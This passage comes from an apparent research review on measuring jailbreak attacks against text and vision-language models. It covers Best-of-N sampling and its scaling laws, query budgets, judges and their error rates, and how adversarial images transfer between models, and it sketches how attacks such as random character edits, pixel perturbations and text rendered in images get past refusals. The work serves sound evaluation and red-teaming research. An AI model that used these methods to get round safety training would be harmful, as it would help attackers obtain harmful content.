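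Many of the successes depended on chance, because the attack needed only one harmful reply. When Hughes and colleagues sent successful image inputs again, 100 times each at temperature 1, only 25% of the replies were harmful on average. At least half of those inputs must therefore have had p at or below 0.5, so they did not lie beyond a safety boundary drawn at that threshold.

Success grew with the number of tries N in a regular way, which Hughes and colleagues fitted with a power law:

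−log(ASR) = aN^(−b).

On a graph with logarithmic scales, −log(ASR) plotted against the number of tries is a straight line with slope −b. If b is about 0.3, −log(ASR) halves each time the number of tries increases tenfold, so a success rate of 25% rises to 50%, then 71%, then 84%. Hughes and colleagues fitted this law to the first 1,000 tries and forecast the final rates. The average error was 4.4 percentage points for text at 10,000 tries, 2.5 for speech at 7,200 and 6.3 for images at 7,200. The forecasts were consistently too low for models on which the attacks reached high final success rates.

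### Why the curve bends slowly

A power law is surprising here, because the failure rate on any single request should fall exponentially, as (1 − p)^K. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, confirmed this on the text data from Best-of-N and traced the power law to the mixture of requests. The easy requests succeed early and leave the hard ones behind, so the average falls more and more slowly. If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, for instance, the average failure rate after K tries is

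∫₀¹ (1 − p)^K dp = 1/(K + 1),

which is close to a power law with exponent 1. More generally, the exponent is b when the density of requests near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1), and under mild conditions only then. The exponent therefore belongs to the set of requests as much as to the model. Llama 3 8B did not follow a power law in the Best-of-N data, and Schaeffer and colleagues point out that every request to it succeeded within the budget, so no group of very hard requests remained to slow the curve down.

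Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use this to forecast attack success rates from fewer tries. They assume that p follows a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and estimate its shape from the number of successes on each request. They tested 12 combinations of text attack, target and judge. Their forecasts of ASR@1,000 from 100 tries per request were off by 1.66 percentage points on average and by 6.05 at worst.

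The simpler approach takes each request's observed success rate as its true p, so it assumes that a request with no successes in 100 tries can never succeed. Its average error was 12.04 points. Feng and colleagues also found a reversal like the one between TAP and Best-of-N. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random character changes succeeded less often than a trained attack model at first but overtook it at 15 tries.

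### The risk in extrapolating

A short test gives little information about the requests that matter most at large budgets. A request with p = 0.001 fails all 100 tries about 90% of the time, so it usually looks the same as a request with p = 0, which never succeeds. After 10,000 tries, the first request has almost certainly succeeded at least once. Forecasting from 100 tries to 10,000 therefore requires an assumption about how many requests are of each kind, which can barely be tested with the data from 100 tries.

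Fitting a straight line to the logarithms has further problems. Kazdan and colleagues note that the points on a curve differ in precision and are not independent, since they come from the same stored tries. The early points may also follow a different trend from the later ones. Suppose the failure rate is 0.9/K + 0.1/K^0.1. The first term is larger at the start but shrinks much faster than the second. A line through the values at K = 1 and K = 10 predicts a failure rate of 0.5% at K = 1,000, about a tenth of the true rate of 5.1%.

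Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes that there is a fixed exponent. He sent 10,000 variations of each of 400 requests to two small Qwen models. The slope of the curve rose from about 0.1 at two tries to above 2 at between 100 and 1,000 tries, with no sign of levelling off. Forecasts with Feng and colleagues' Beta distribution, fitted to at most 100 variations, typically missed the failure rate at larger budgets by a factor of 1.7 on one model and 1.9 on the other. Biroli's own model, in which the logarithm of p is roughly normally distributed across requests, missed by a factor of about 1.2. However, fitting it took 300 replies to each of the 100 variations. That is 30,000 replies per request, three times the budget being forecast, so the result is better evidence about the shape of the curve than about how to save queries.

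Biroli also explains why some measured curves end in an exponential. In a finite test set, eventually only the hardest request still contributes to the average failure rate, which then falls exponentially. A larger test set would postpone this, so the sudden steepening is not evidence about the target model. His experiments are limited because the models were small and most of the variations were random noise added to the model's internal representation of the words, which an outsider cannot alter. However, character changes gave curves of similar structure.

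None of these later studies tested images. The only forecast for images comes from Hughes and colleagues, and it had the largest error of their three forecasts. Forecasts also assume that the target responds to the ten-thousandth query as it would to the first, and that the judge makes no mistakes. Even a low rate of false positives adds up over that many replies.

### Counting calls or counting computation

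He and colleagues give three reasons for using target calls as the common budget. Every black-box attack has to query the target, while only some use an attacker model or a surrogate. Calls are scarce because providers limit access and may suspend accounts that send many harmful requests. Anyone running the attack can count calls, but they don't know how much computation a closed model uses.

The argument for counting computation is that calls can require vastly different amounts of it. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) borrow the work factor from computer security, where it means the effort needed to break a system. They estimate the floating-point operations of every model involved, using the rule that a model with P parameters needs about 2PL operations to process L tokens. They then plot the success rate against total operations and find the number needed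 to reach 50%.

On Qwen2.5-7B, a template attack reached 50% after 22.8 trillion operations, PAIR after 38.9 trillion, and GCG, which uses gradients to edit a string of tokens, after 399.7 trillion. All three had the same limit of ten steps, but each GCG step tests 128 candidate strings on the target model. Counting every evaluation instead of every step would have shown most of the difference in operations.

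Counting operations can also overstate how many more tries an attacker needs against a larger model. The template attack's success rate within ten steps fell only from 99% on the 0.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 to 94% on the 7-billion-parameter version, but the operations needed to reach 50% rose from 8.2 to 22.8 trillion. Some of that increase occurs because the larger model uses more computation for each reply.

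The operation totals are uncertain even for open models. By the paper's formula, its 8-billion-parameter judge would need about 30 trillion operations to process one reply of the stated length. Several of the published totals are smaller than that, so they cannot include the judge as described.

A count of target calls alone can leave out most of an attack's model calls. Against Llama-3.1-8B on JailbreakBench, ReNeLLM reached 60% success with one target call per request but averaged 17.5 calls to its attacker model. PAIR needed more target calls (13) but fewer attacker calls (7.1). He et al. therefore list attacker calls separately, but their figure for ReNeLLM leaves out the prompt filter that checks each rewrite.

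Total computation is a useful measure when an attacker can choose between improving an input and drawing more replies to it. In *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) treat this choice as dividing one computing budget between the two. Adding repeated sampling to existing attacks raised success rates by up to 37% and efficiency by up to a factor of 100. They also found that many common ways of optimising a prompt had little effect on how harmful the replies were.

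For an attack on someone else's service, the number of calls to the target is the better main measure, because the provider can see and restrict those calls. Computation better indicates whether an attacker has the resources for the attack, especially when most of the work runs on the attacker's own machines. Adding the two into one number loses information, since a thousand steps on a private surrogate carry very different risks for the attacker than a thousand queries to a monitored service.

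### What a multimodal study should report

Papers should report the full curve of success rate against query budget, or at least ASR@B at several budgets including B = 1, along with the number of failures at the largest budget. They should count every input sent to the target, including the two probes used to estimate a slope, the ten replies that PBI-Attack averages for each candidate, and any call the service blocks. He et al. count only generated responses, which suits text attacks but would miss queries that return token probabilities without a reply.

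Some queries serve many requests, as when ZO-SPSA optimises a single image for all of them. In another experiment, Hughes and colleagues wrote a prefix into every picture, which raised the success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 32% to 70%. Each search for a prefix ran for at most 30 rounds of four requests, or 120 target calls, which is less than one call per request in the test set of 159. A study should report the number of shared queries separately from the number of requests they served, so that readers can work out the average for their own case.

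If an attack learns from one request to the next, the order of the requests matters too. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) compares methods of choosing from a library of 30 text attacks. Some of these methods use the results on earlier requests, and the paper averages their performance over five request orders. It reports the tokens used for attacking separately from those used for choosing the attack. Its budget is five attempts with attacks from the library, but one attempt is not necessarily one target call.

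A count of the work done outside the target model should include steps on a surrogate model, calls to attacker models, generated images and calls to a judge. Token use also matters, because each image adds tokens to its query. At Gemma 3's 256 visual tokens per image, 7,200 attempts with one image each use about 1.8 million tokens for the images alone.

Baselines need the same number of queries as the attack. For an image attack that uses B queries, one baseline sends the original image-text pair B times, and another sends B random variations of it. Without these baselines, a success rate that comes from repetition looks like the result of the search.

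For attacks with independent tries, the evaluator should continue after the first success and publish the number of successes on each request. If s of m stored tries succeeded, then

1 − C(m−s, K) / C(m, K)

is an unbiased estimate of the chance of success within K tries, for any K up to m, where C(m, K) is the number of ways to choose K tries from m. With one success in 100 stored tries, the estimate for 50 tries is exactly 50%. For adaptive attacks, the evaluator needs several complete runs. In either case the number of requests limits the precision. An ASR of 60% has a standard error of about seven percentage points with 50 requests and 3.5 with 200, however many queries the attack spends on each.

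## Deciding whether a response counts as unsafe

A judge determines which attack attempts count as successes, so its mistakes directly affect the success rate. Researchers use five kinds of judge: lists of refusal phrases, toxicity classifiers, trained safety classifiers, language models with a rubric (written scoring instructions), and people. These judges don't all measure the same thing. A phrase list detects whether the model declined, a toxicity classifier detects offensive language, and a rubric can include whether the reply would help the attacker.

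### What each judge takes for success

Phrase matching searches the reply for expressions such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot" and counts the attack as a success if it finds none. It takes almost no compute and always gives the same result on the same text. But it wrongly counts gibberish and changes of subject as successes, and an apology followed by full instructions as a failure.

Toxicity classifiers, like those that guide PBI-Attack, can miss a polite but harmful answer. They can also count a toxic sentence as a success when it doesn't answer the request. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes a reply that swears, calls the request fun, and then only splits the question into fragments. OpenAI's moderation tool and a judge based on GPT-4 both rated it a complete jailbreak.

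A trained safety classifier is a model fine-tuned on labelled replies to sort new ones into safe and unsafe. The HarmBench classifier, for example, is a fine-tuned version of Llama 2 13B. Such a classifier is fast and gives reproducible results, but it may misclassify replies in styles that were rare in its training data, such as fiction or a mixture of languages.

A rubric asks a general-purpose language model to grade the reply on stated criteria. In StrongREJECT, the rubric of Souly and colleagues, the judge decides whether the model refused and rates how specific and how convincing the reply is. The score is

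score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2,

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. The two ratings run from 1 to 5, and the software rescales each to run from 0 to 1. A reply rated 4 for specificity and 2 for convincingness therefore scores (0.75 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.5. The version of *StrongREJECT* in Inspect, a framework for running model evaluations, reports scores from 0 to 5, apparently without the rescaling. A useless reply that doesn't refuse would then score 1 out of 5 instead of 0.

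The StrongREJECT formula has no term for accuracy, so a fluent, detailed but false answer can get the maximum score. Its software documentation lists a variant in which the judge receives a correct answer and also rates accuracy.

People can recognise a useless answer in an unfamiliar style, but human rating is slow and expensive. Souly and colleagues spent $2,500 on having five people rate each of 1,361 replies, and took the median as the reference score. Grading several thousand replies with GPT-4o-mini cost them less than $1. The table compares six automated judges with the human scores. Errors are average absolute differences on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column gives the rank correlation between the judge's and the human ordering of the attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo (1 is the same order, −1 the reverse).

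| Judge | Error, all replies | Error, replies people rated above zero | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | 0.580 | 0.372 | −0.39 |
| OpenAI moderation tool | 0.197 | 0.761 | −0.10 |
| PAIR's language-model judge | 0.205 | 0.224 | 0.25 |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.090 | 0.239 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT, small trained model | 0.084 | 0.244 | 0.90 |
| StrongREJECT, rubric | 0.077 | 0.196 | 0.85 |

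The published averages imply that people rated only about a quarter of the replies above zero, and that phrase matching counted about 65% of the rest as successes. The moderation tool's overall error is fairly low because it passes nearly everything, which is correct for most of these replies but badly wrong for the harmful ones.

Phrase matching ranked the attacks in roughly the wrong order. Souly and colleagues attribute this to jailbreaks making models' answers worse as a side effect. When they applied 37 jailbreaks to Dolphin, a model without safety training, the ones that most reduced refusals in other models also tended to make Dolphin's answers worse. The same attacks tended to lower GPT-4o's scores on harmless multiple-choice questions. A method that garbles a request may get past the refusal because the model can no longer interpret it.

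Souly and colleagues set out to measure how useful a response is to the attacker, so their comparison favours judges that measure usefulness. It also covers only text, and images add another problem. If the prompt asks for item 2 on a card in the picture, a judge given only the prompt and the reply cannot tell what the model agreed to do. The judge also needs the original request, and sometimes the picture.

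### Eight attacks under three judges

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight text attacks on Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B, using 50 AdvBench requests per model. They graded the replies with a list of refusal phrases, a trained classifier, and Qwen3-30B following the StrongREJECT instructions, where a score above 0.5 counted as a success. The table gives the average success rate (%) across the three models.

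| Attack | Refusal phrases | Trained classifier | Rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 96.0 | 62.7 | 2.7 |
| PAIR | 91.3 | 46.0 | 20.7 |
| Rewriting | 88.0 | 15.3 | 22.7 |
| GCG | 66.0 | 21.3 | 26.7 |
| DeepInception (nested fiction) | 66.0 | 0.0 | 37.3 |
| AutoDAN (genetic search) | 63.3 | 6.7 | 36.7 |
| PAP (persuasion) | 62.0 | 6.7 | 52.7 |
| Examples of compliance in the prompt | 14.0 | 1.3 | 15.3 |
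| No attack | 12.7 | 1.3 | 8.0 |

Translating requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic was the most successful attack when replies were scored with the phrase list, but the least successful when they were scored with the rubric. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of the final replies from Vicuna and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. None of those 31 replies helps an attacker, so the rubric is much more accurate for this attack.

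The judges cannot be ranked from lenient to strict. The classifier gave DeepInception a success rate of 0%, compared with 37.3% under the rubric, but it gave translation 62.7%. Phrase matching was sometimes stricter than the rubric. It gave the persuasion attack on Vicuna a success rate of 92%, compared with 100% under the rubric, presumably because some replies contained a phrase from the list but still complied.

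Part of the disagreement comes from how the study chose replies for grading. Four of the attacks produced several replies per request. The phrase list recorded a success if any reply passed, and the rubric used the highest score, but the classifier graded only one reply, which a separate model had picked. Nguyen and colleagues also did not check Qwen3-30B's grades against human labels, and Souly and colleagues had measured the accuracy of their rubric with a different grading model.

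In a second experiment, Nguyen and colleagues sent the 50 requests to Llama 2 unchanged, 100 times each, at an ordinary sampling temperature of 0.8. When sent only once, none of the unchanged requests had succeeded on this model under any judge. With 100 tries, the success rate was 100% by the phrase list, 80% by the classifier and 50% by the rubric. One of the researchers read the replies informally and put the rate at about 42%. Some replies without refusal phrases were incoherent text containing words from the request. If the lower figures are roughly right, Llama 2 gave at least one unsafe answer to nearly half the requests without any attack.

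### How a search magnifies a judge's mistakes

A judge that is accurate on single replies can still be unreliable for a search, because the search gives it many chances to make a mistake. Let f be the false-positive rate, the share of safe replies that the judge calls unsafe. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success in B safe replies is

1 − (1 − f)^B.

If the judge wrongly marks 2% of safe replies as unsafe (f = 0.02) and each attack is allowed 50 queries (B = 50), an attack that never works would have a reported success rate of 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. To keep that figure below 5%, f would have to be about one in a thousand. Confirming such a low error rate would require the judge to label around 3,000 safe replies without an error, which is more than twice as many replies as Souly and colleagues had people rate.

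If the rubric judge graded all 100 replies to each request, a false-positive rate of only 0.7% would produce the 50% success rate for unchanged requests, even with no real successes. The informal reading makes it unlikely that false positives are the full explanation, but one person did that reading without written criteria.

The judge's errors are rarely independent. If the model repeats the same short refusal 50 times, a consistent judge gives 50 identical verdicts, and the chance of a mistake barely grows. A search that adapts to the scores makes a mistake more likely, because it moves towards whatever the judge scores highly. In the bicycle problem, a judge that looks for the word "blue" could lead the search to a photograph for which the model answers "It is certainly not blue".

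The judge that guides a search should not also grade its results. Suppose one candidate in a thousand draws an unsafe reply, and the guiding judge flags 90% of unsafe replies but also 2% of safe ones. Out of 100,000 candidates, it flags 90 unsafe replies and about 2,000 safe ones, so only 4% of the flagged replies are unsafe. Grading those replies again with the same judge removes almost none of the errors, and none if the judge always gives the same verdict on the same text. A second judge with the same error rate but independent errors would reject 98% of the false successes.

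Even with a separate final judge, the measured success rate can be too low, because a search that stops at a false success never tries the later candidates, one of which might have worked. The final judge may also make the same mistakes as the one used during the search, especially if they come from the same model family or were trained on the same data.

The Nguyen study used Qwen3-30B as its final rubric judge and also inside two of the attacks. The model wrote the persuasive prompts in PAP, which had the highest rubric score, and judged each round of the search in PAIR, which came sixth of eight. The overlap may have helped PAP, but it evidently did not guarantee a high score.

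### When two success rates can be compared

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat a success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, much as the survival rate in a medical trial estimates what would happen to other patients. They give two conditions that are together enough to make a comparison meaningful. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the two underlying probabilities are worth comparing, and the second, measurement validity, is that each reported rate measures its probability. A trial that compared two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another would fail the first condition, and enrolling more patients would not fix this.

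Chouldechova and colleagues' main example of a failure of coherence is a published comparison of two text attacks on a Llama 2 model. One attack had a success rate of 89%, based on the best of 392 replies to each request, while the other, GCG, had a rate of 31%, based on a single reply to each. In their own test on Llama 2-7B, they got a success rate of 83% by sending each unchanged request 50 times at a high temperature. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study of the same model had reached 88%, under a similar but not identical judge.

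An attack success rate can be invalid because of the requests or because of the judge. One set of supposedly forbidden requests includes asking for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues consider one of the set's ten requests about political activities a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two clearly acceptable. A model that answers such requests is behaving normally, but it gets a high attack success rate.

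For the judge, let α be the true success rate on single replies, s the share of unsafe replies that the judge recognises, and f the false-positive rate. The expected measured rate is

sα + f(1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems with the same true rate of unsafe responses, 50%, and a judge that is 80% accurate on both. The measured rates are 60% and 46%. This happens if, for instance, the judge flags a fraction s = 0.90 of unsafe responses and f = 0.30 of safe ones on the first system, but s = 0.76 and f = 0.16 on the second. The true rate is (measured rate − f) / (s − f), which gives 50% in each case, but calculating it requires s and f, and the judge's overall accuracy is not enough.

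A judge's error rate can differ between target models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a report that two judges often mistook a kind of safe reply typical of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made that mistake with other models. They recommend publishing a judge's error rates separately for each target and each attack.

### One model in two multimodal studies

Two multimodal studies tested some of the same attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash but defined success differently. *OmniSafeBench-MM* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) scored each reply from 1 to 10 for harmfulness, and from 1 to 5 for both how well it matched the request and how detailed it was. It counted a reply as a success if all three scores were at least 3. *OpenRT* (Wang and colleagues) used GPT-4o-mini to grade replies from 1 to 5 and counted only a 5, full compliance, as a success.

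| Attack | OmniSafeBench-MM | OpenRT |
|---|---|---|
| MML | 50.7% | 98.0% |
| CS-DJ | 32.0% | 39.5% |
| HIMRD | 30.6% | 70.0% |
| HADES | 24.5% | 29.5% |
| Query-relevant images | 24.2% | 16.0% |
| JOOD | 21.4% | 61.5% |
| SI-Attack | 16.7% | 82.5% |
| FigStep | 15.8% | 12.0% |

No single factor converts the rates in one column to those in the other. SI-Attack ranks seventh in one column and second in the other, and two attacks had higher success rates in OmniSafeBench-MM while six had higher rates in OpenRT. OpenRT's strict threshold cannot explain its higher rates, because counting scores of 4 as successes could only raise them.

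The rates are hard to compare because they are based on different requests and different definitions of success. OpenRT drew its requests from HarmBench, while Jia and colleagues generated their own in 50 categories. OpenRT also configures the query budget and other settings separately for each attack, which could matter a great deal for SI-Attack because it searches over rearranged inputs. The target model may also differ, since OpenRT's description of the experiment names the "Thinking" version of Gemini 2.5 Flash.

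Validity is just as uncertain, because neither paper reports its judge's error rates for each attack, and Jia and colleagues don't name the model that assigned their scores. MML hides the request in a form that the model has to decode, so a reply may restate the request at length before, or instead of, answering it. One judge might count such replies as unsafe and the other might not. The 98.0% and the 50.7% could both be correct by their own judges' criteria, but their difference isn't reliable evidence of whether Gemini became less safe or the attack improved. Grading the same stored replies with both judges would show how much of the gap comes from the judging.

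### The part that is chance

A finite set of requests adds sampling error even when the judge is perfect. Guan and colleagues' ZO-SPSA image succeeded on 83 of 100 requests to InstructBLIP. For an observed rate p on n requests, Wilson's formula gives a 95% confidence interval of

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

If an attack succeeds on 83 of 100 requests, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 74% to 89%. The same attack reached 73% on LLaVA. If the two tests were independent, the ten-point gap would be only about 1.7 standard errors, so chance could explain it. Because both models received the same requests, comparing their results on each request could be more precise, but this requires the individual outcomes.

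Small tests give wide confidence intervals. The rubric's 50% success rate for unchanged requests to Llama 2 is based on 50 requests, so its interval runs from 37% to 63%, which includes the informal estimate of 42%. A test with no successes in 50 requests is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%.

These intervals assume that the requests were drawn independently from the population of interest. Near-duplicates make the effective sample smaller. Souly and colleagues found that 24 of the 520 prompts in AdvBench, the source of ZO-SPSA's requests, are requests for instructions for the same kind of weapon. Even so, sampling error is far too small to explain the gap between 50.7% and 98.0% for MML.

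### What shared test suites settle

Shared test suites remove some of these differences by standardising parts of the experiment. OmniSafeBench-MM supplies requests in nine risk areas, phrased as questions, commands or statements. It also includes code for 13 attacks and 15 defences, and a common scoring rule. OpenRT provides a common interface for its attacks, so a researcher can change the target or the judge without rewriting the attack.

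*PHANTOM* (Gallivanone, Khodadadi and colleagues, 2026) distributes finished inputs, which anyone can send to a new model without running a search. It merges requests from four earlier collections, adds a category on child safety, and uses five attacks to produce 47,524 image-prompt pairs from a pool of 7,826 requests. The tests used 1,100 pairs per attack, 20 from each of 55 subcategories, and one publicly available classifier graded every reply.

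Testing with image-prompt pairs prepared in advance keeps the number of queries equal, but it cannot measure an attack that adapts to its target. A low rate of unsafe responses may mean only that inputs prepared on other models work poorly on the one being tested. If a suite reports results only for the complete pairs, readers cannot tell how much the image and the prompt each contributed. With 20 pairs per subcategory, a rate near 50% has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, so the suite is better suited to comparing overall rates than to finding a model's weakest subject.

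The published results may not fully follow the fixed selection either. The ethical and social risks category has four subcategories, so it should have 80 pairs for each attack. GPT-5.5's rate of 91.25% for MML is 73 out of 80. GPT-5.4's rate of 71.76% matches 61 out of 85, but no whole number out of 80. The two models therefore seem to have received different sets of inputs, which weakens the comparison between them for that attack.

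The suites also leave open what should count as a successful attack. OmniSafeBench-MM's three scores preserve information that a yes-or-no verdict loses. GPT-5's replies to FigStep averaged 3.70 for detail but 1.76 for harmfulness, and 4.2% counted as successes, so the model mostly gave detailed but harmless answers. The rule for combining the scores is harder to defend, because a reply that scores 3 on all three measures is a success, while one with the highest possible harmfulness score and a 2 for detail is a failure.

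Gallivanone and colleagues count an empty reply as a failed attack. This is reasonable for a finished product, where a filter may have blocked the answer, but it counts the filter's block as the model's own safety, and a technical fault could also produce an empty reply. They did not inspect the replies by hand, and they warn that their attack success rates depend on the classifier they chose. Recent models often include some harmful content in a long and otherwise harmless answer, which raises the measured rate for models that give long answers. Using the same classifier for every model keeps the procedure consistent, but its error rate may still be higher for models that write more.

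## From small open models to deployed systems

Most of the pixel searches described so far, including ZO-SPSA and most of Zer0-Jack's tests, ran on MiniGPT-4, InstructBLIP or LLaVA, open models from 2023. These models refuse far less often than newer models. In *Scenes as an Attack Surface*, Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave two open models the same 50 harmful requests as plain text. LLaVA-1.5-13B complied with 50% of them, and the newer Qwen3-VL-8B with 4%. An attack has far fewer refusals to overcome on a model that already answers half the requests.

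Newer models also vary widely in how vulnerable they are to attack. In *SteeringFrames*, Bissenali, Kang and Gkioxari (2026) tested three recent open models with imgJP, a 2024 attack that uses gradients to make an agreeable opening more likely. Across 100 requests, the attack raised the success rate from 4% to 84% on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, from 10% to 42% on Gemma-3-12B and from 2% to 11% on Ministral-3-14B. Bissenali and colleagues were testing imgJP as a rival to their own method and may not have tuned it for each model. Still, a zeroth-order search only estimates the gradients that imgJP computes exactly, so it would probably do no better with the same objective. The high rates on the 2023 models show that such a search can work, but they don't reliably indicate how often it would work on a current model.

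### What a deployed service changes

A service may resize and re-encode an uploaded picture before the model processes it. Suppose it halves the width and height by averaging each 2 × 2 block of pixels. If an attacker has moved every colour value up or down by 8 levels at random, averaging typically shrinks the changes to 4 levels, whereas a smooth pattern many pixels wide keeps nearly all of its strength.

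Bissenali and colleagues measured the effect of such processing on an attack that adds a trained frame around a photograph. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, blurring the picture by half a pixel lowered the average StrongREJECT score from 0.39 to 0.16, and saving it as a JPEG at the highest quality had a similar effect. The model's accuracy on ordinary questions about pictures stayed at 70%. Suppressing a second frame, trained to withstand processing, took enough blur to lower accuracy to 64% or enough compression to lower it to 60%, so defending against such frames also makes the model less accurate for honest users.

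When a search queries the service directly, every result already reflects this processing. It matters more for images prepared on another model and for searches with probes so small that rounding can erase them.

The attacker also can't reproduce the service's hidden system prompt or its separate filters. In Anthropic's tests, the system prompt cut the failure rate about elevenfold. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI added classifiers that use the model's internal activations to detect cyber abuse. An attacker can't learn when such a filter would intervene by testing an open model on their own machine. Many services also withhold the token probabilities that ZO-SPSA and Zer0-Jack need.

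An agreeable opening is less likely to lead to a harmful answer in models that reason before answering, because they have more opportunity to reconsider. Even without a long reasoning stage, Gemma-3-12B often began with the agreeable phrase that one version of the frame attack aimed for, then refused. But reasoning does not guarantee safety. On 400 harmful image-question pairs, Wu and colleagues recorded attack success rates of 15.0% for Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B and 93.75% for GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, the lowest and highest of nine models.

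Commercial models may also change during a study. OpenAI warns that the scores it now publishes for earlier models may come from versions updated after launch, so an outside study that runs for weeks could test two versions under one name. Developers also release successors quickly. In its card of July 24, 2026, Anthropic called Claude Fable 5 its most capable general-access model, and it has since published a card for Fable 5.1. Wu and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Luna, but OpenAI had already added GPT-6 Luna to its documentation by September 22.

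### Why early images did not transfer

A transfer attack avoids most of these obstacles during the search by preparing the image on a surrogate model. The image must still work on the target, and the first large study found that it rarely did. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, attacked and tested more than 40 open models. They used gradients to find universal images, each of which works with many different requests. Each image succeeded on the model it was optimised for, usually within 500 steps, but had little or no effect on other models, even those with the same vision encoder or language model. An image optimised on eight models at once worked on all eight, but on no model outside the group.

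The exceptions involved near-copies. Schaeffer and colleagues used four models with identical starting weights and overlapping training data. An image optimised on one model raised the harmfulness score of the other three, as judged by Claude 3 Opus, from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the model used to optimise it. Further training also weakened the attack. An image optimised on a model after one pass through the training data produced a score of about 40% on the same model after three passes, not far above the 30% without an attack.

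Schaeffer and colleagues achieved strong transfer with eight near-copies of the target. Outsiders have no near-copies of a closed model, but if a company fine-tuned a public model for its product, the public model may serve as one. Bissenali and colleagues trained a frame on Qwen2.5-VL-7B to make it give wrong answers, then used the frame on two models that other developers had fine-tuned from it for coding and mathematics. Accuracy fell by 21 to 39 percentage points on four benchmarks. Making a model answer wrongly is different from making it drop a refusal, so a jailbreak image might not survive fine-tuning as well. Even so, a product built on open weights looks more exposed than one whose weights have never been public.

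### Better transfer in 2026

Two studies report more success, including on commercial models. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents UltraBreak, which optimises one image on Qwen2-VL-7B for use with any request. The search repeatedly moves, rotates and resizes the image, penalises abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, and rewards replies close in meaning to the wanted one, even if the words differ. *Text-Anchored Semantic Perturbations for Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) presents TA-SPA, which starts instead from a picture related to the request. It changes each colour value by at most 8/255, guided by CLIP, an open pair of encoders trained to match pictures with captions.

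| Attack | Target | Judge | No attack | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraBreak | five open models, AdvBench | language model | 6.0% | 52.2% |
| UltraBreak | GPT-4.1-nano | language model | 26.0% | 38.8% |
| UltraBreak | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | language model | 28.0% | 42.0% |
| UltraBreak | Claude 3 Haiku | language model | 6.0% | 16.0% |
| UltraBreak, retested by Bissenali and colleagues | three open models, JailbreakBench | HarmBench classifier | 5.3% | 12.7% |
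| TA-SPA | GPT-4o | GPT-4 | not given | 52.3% |
| TA-SPA | Gemini | GPT-4 | not given | 68.9% |
| TA-SPA | ERNIE | GPT-4 | not given | 35.7% |

Cui and colleagues left the most harmful requests out of UltraBreak's tests on the three commercial models, partly to avoid getting blocked. The reported percentages are consistent with a set of about 50 requests, so the attack added only five to seven successes per model. Pooled over the three models, the gain is about 2.4 standard errors, which makes a real effect likely but leaves its size uncertain.

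The retest by Bissenali and colleagues, which used the image that Cui and colleagues had released, was less favourable. Most of the improvement was on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a later model from the surrogate's family, where success rose from 4% to 21%. It fell from 10% to 9% on Gemma-3-12B and rose from 2% to 8% on Ministral-3-14B. The requests and judge differed from those in the original study, so the retest doesn't refute the 52.2% figure, but it suggests that the figure depends heavily on the choice of targets.

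Other work also suggests that attacks transfer between models. INFER+, the attack in *Overloading Large Vision-Language Models for Jailbreaking* (2026), succeeded on 83.9% of MM-SafetyBench requests to InternVL3.5 when optimised on that model, 82.4% when optimised on Qwen2-VL, and 80.3% when optimised on Llama 3.2-Vision. *Jailbreak Connectivity* (2026) describes a method that estimates during its search whether other models would refuse, and names Gemini 3.1 Pro as a closed target. PBI-Attack's results on closed models don't measure transfer alone, because its search continued using the target's own replies.

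### Pixel noise or visible meaning?

The controls in both studies suggest that the gains come mostly from things other than fine pixel noise. UltraBreak adds a fixed instruction to the prompt as well as an image, so comparing it with a plain request measures the combined effect of both. On AdvBench, the instruction alone succeeded on 25.5% of requests, averaged over four open models other than the surrogate. Adding the image raised this to 57.6%. On one of the four, LLaVA-1.6, the image added almost nothing, since the instruction alone already succeeded 91% of the time. Cui and colleagues report no such control for the commercial models, so the wording could account for some or all of the gain on those models.

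Removing the random movements and the smoothing from UltraBreak lowered the AdvBench average to 29.9%, only about four points above the instruction alone. This is consistent with Schaeffer and colleagues' finding that ordinary optimised images barely transfer. With both constraints, letter-like shapes emerged in the image. Cui and colleagues argue that different models respond to these shapes in similar ways because they all learned to read text in pictures. This is plausible, but the ablation shows that the constraints improve transfer without showing why.

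FigStep, which puts the request into the image as readable text, does nearly as well as UltraBreak without any optimisation. It averaged 66.5% on the SafeBench requests over the same five open models, compared with 71.1% for UltraBreak. UltraBreak's advantage is that it uses the same image for every request, while FigStep needs a new one each time.

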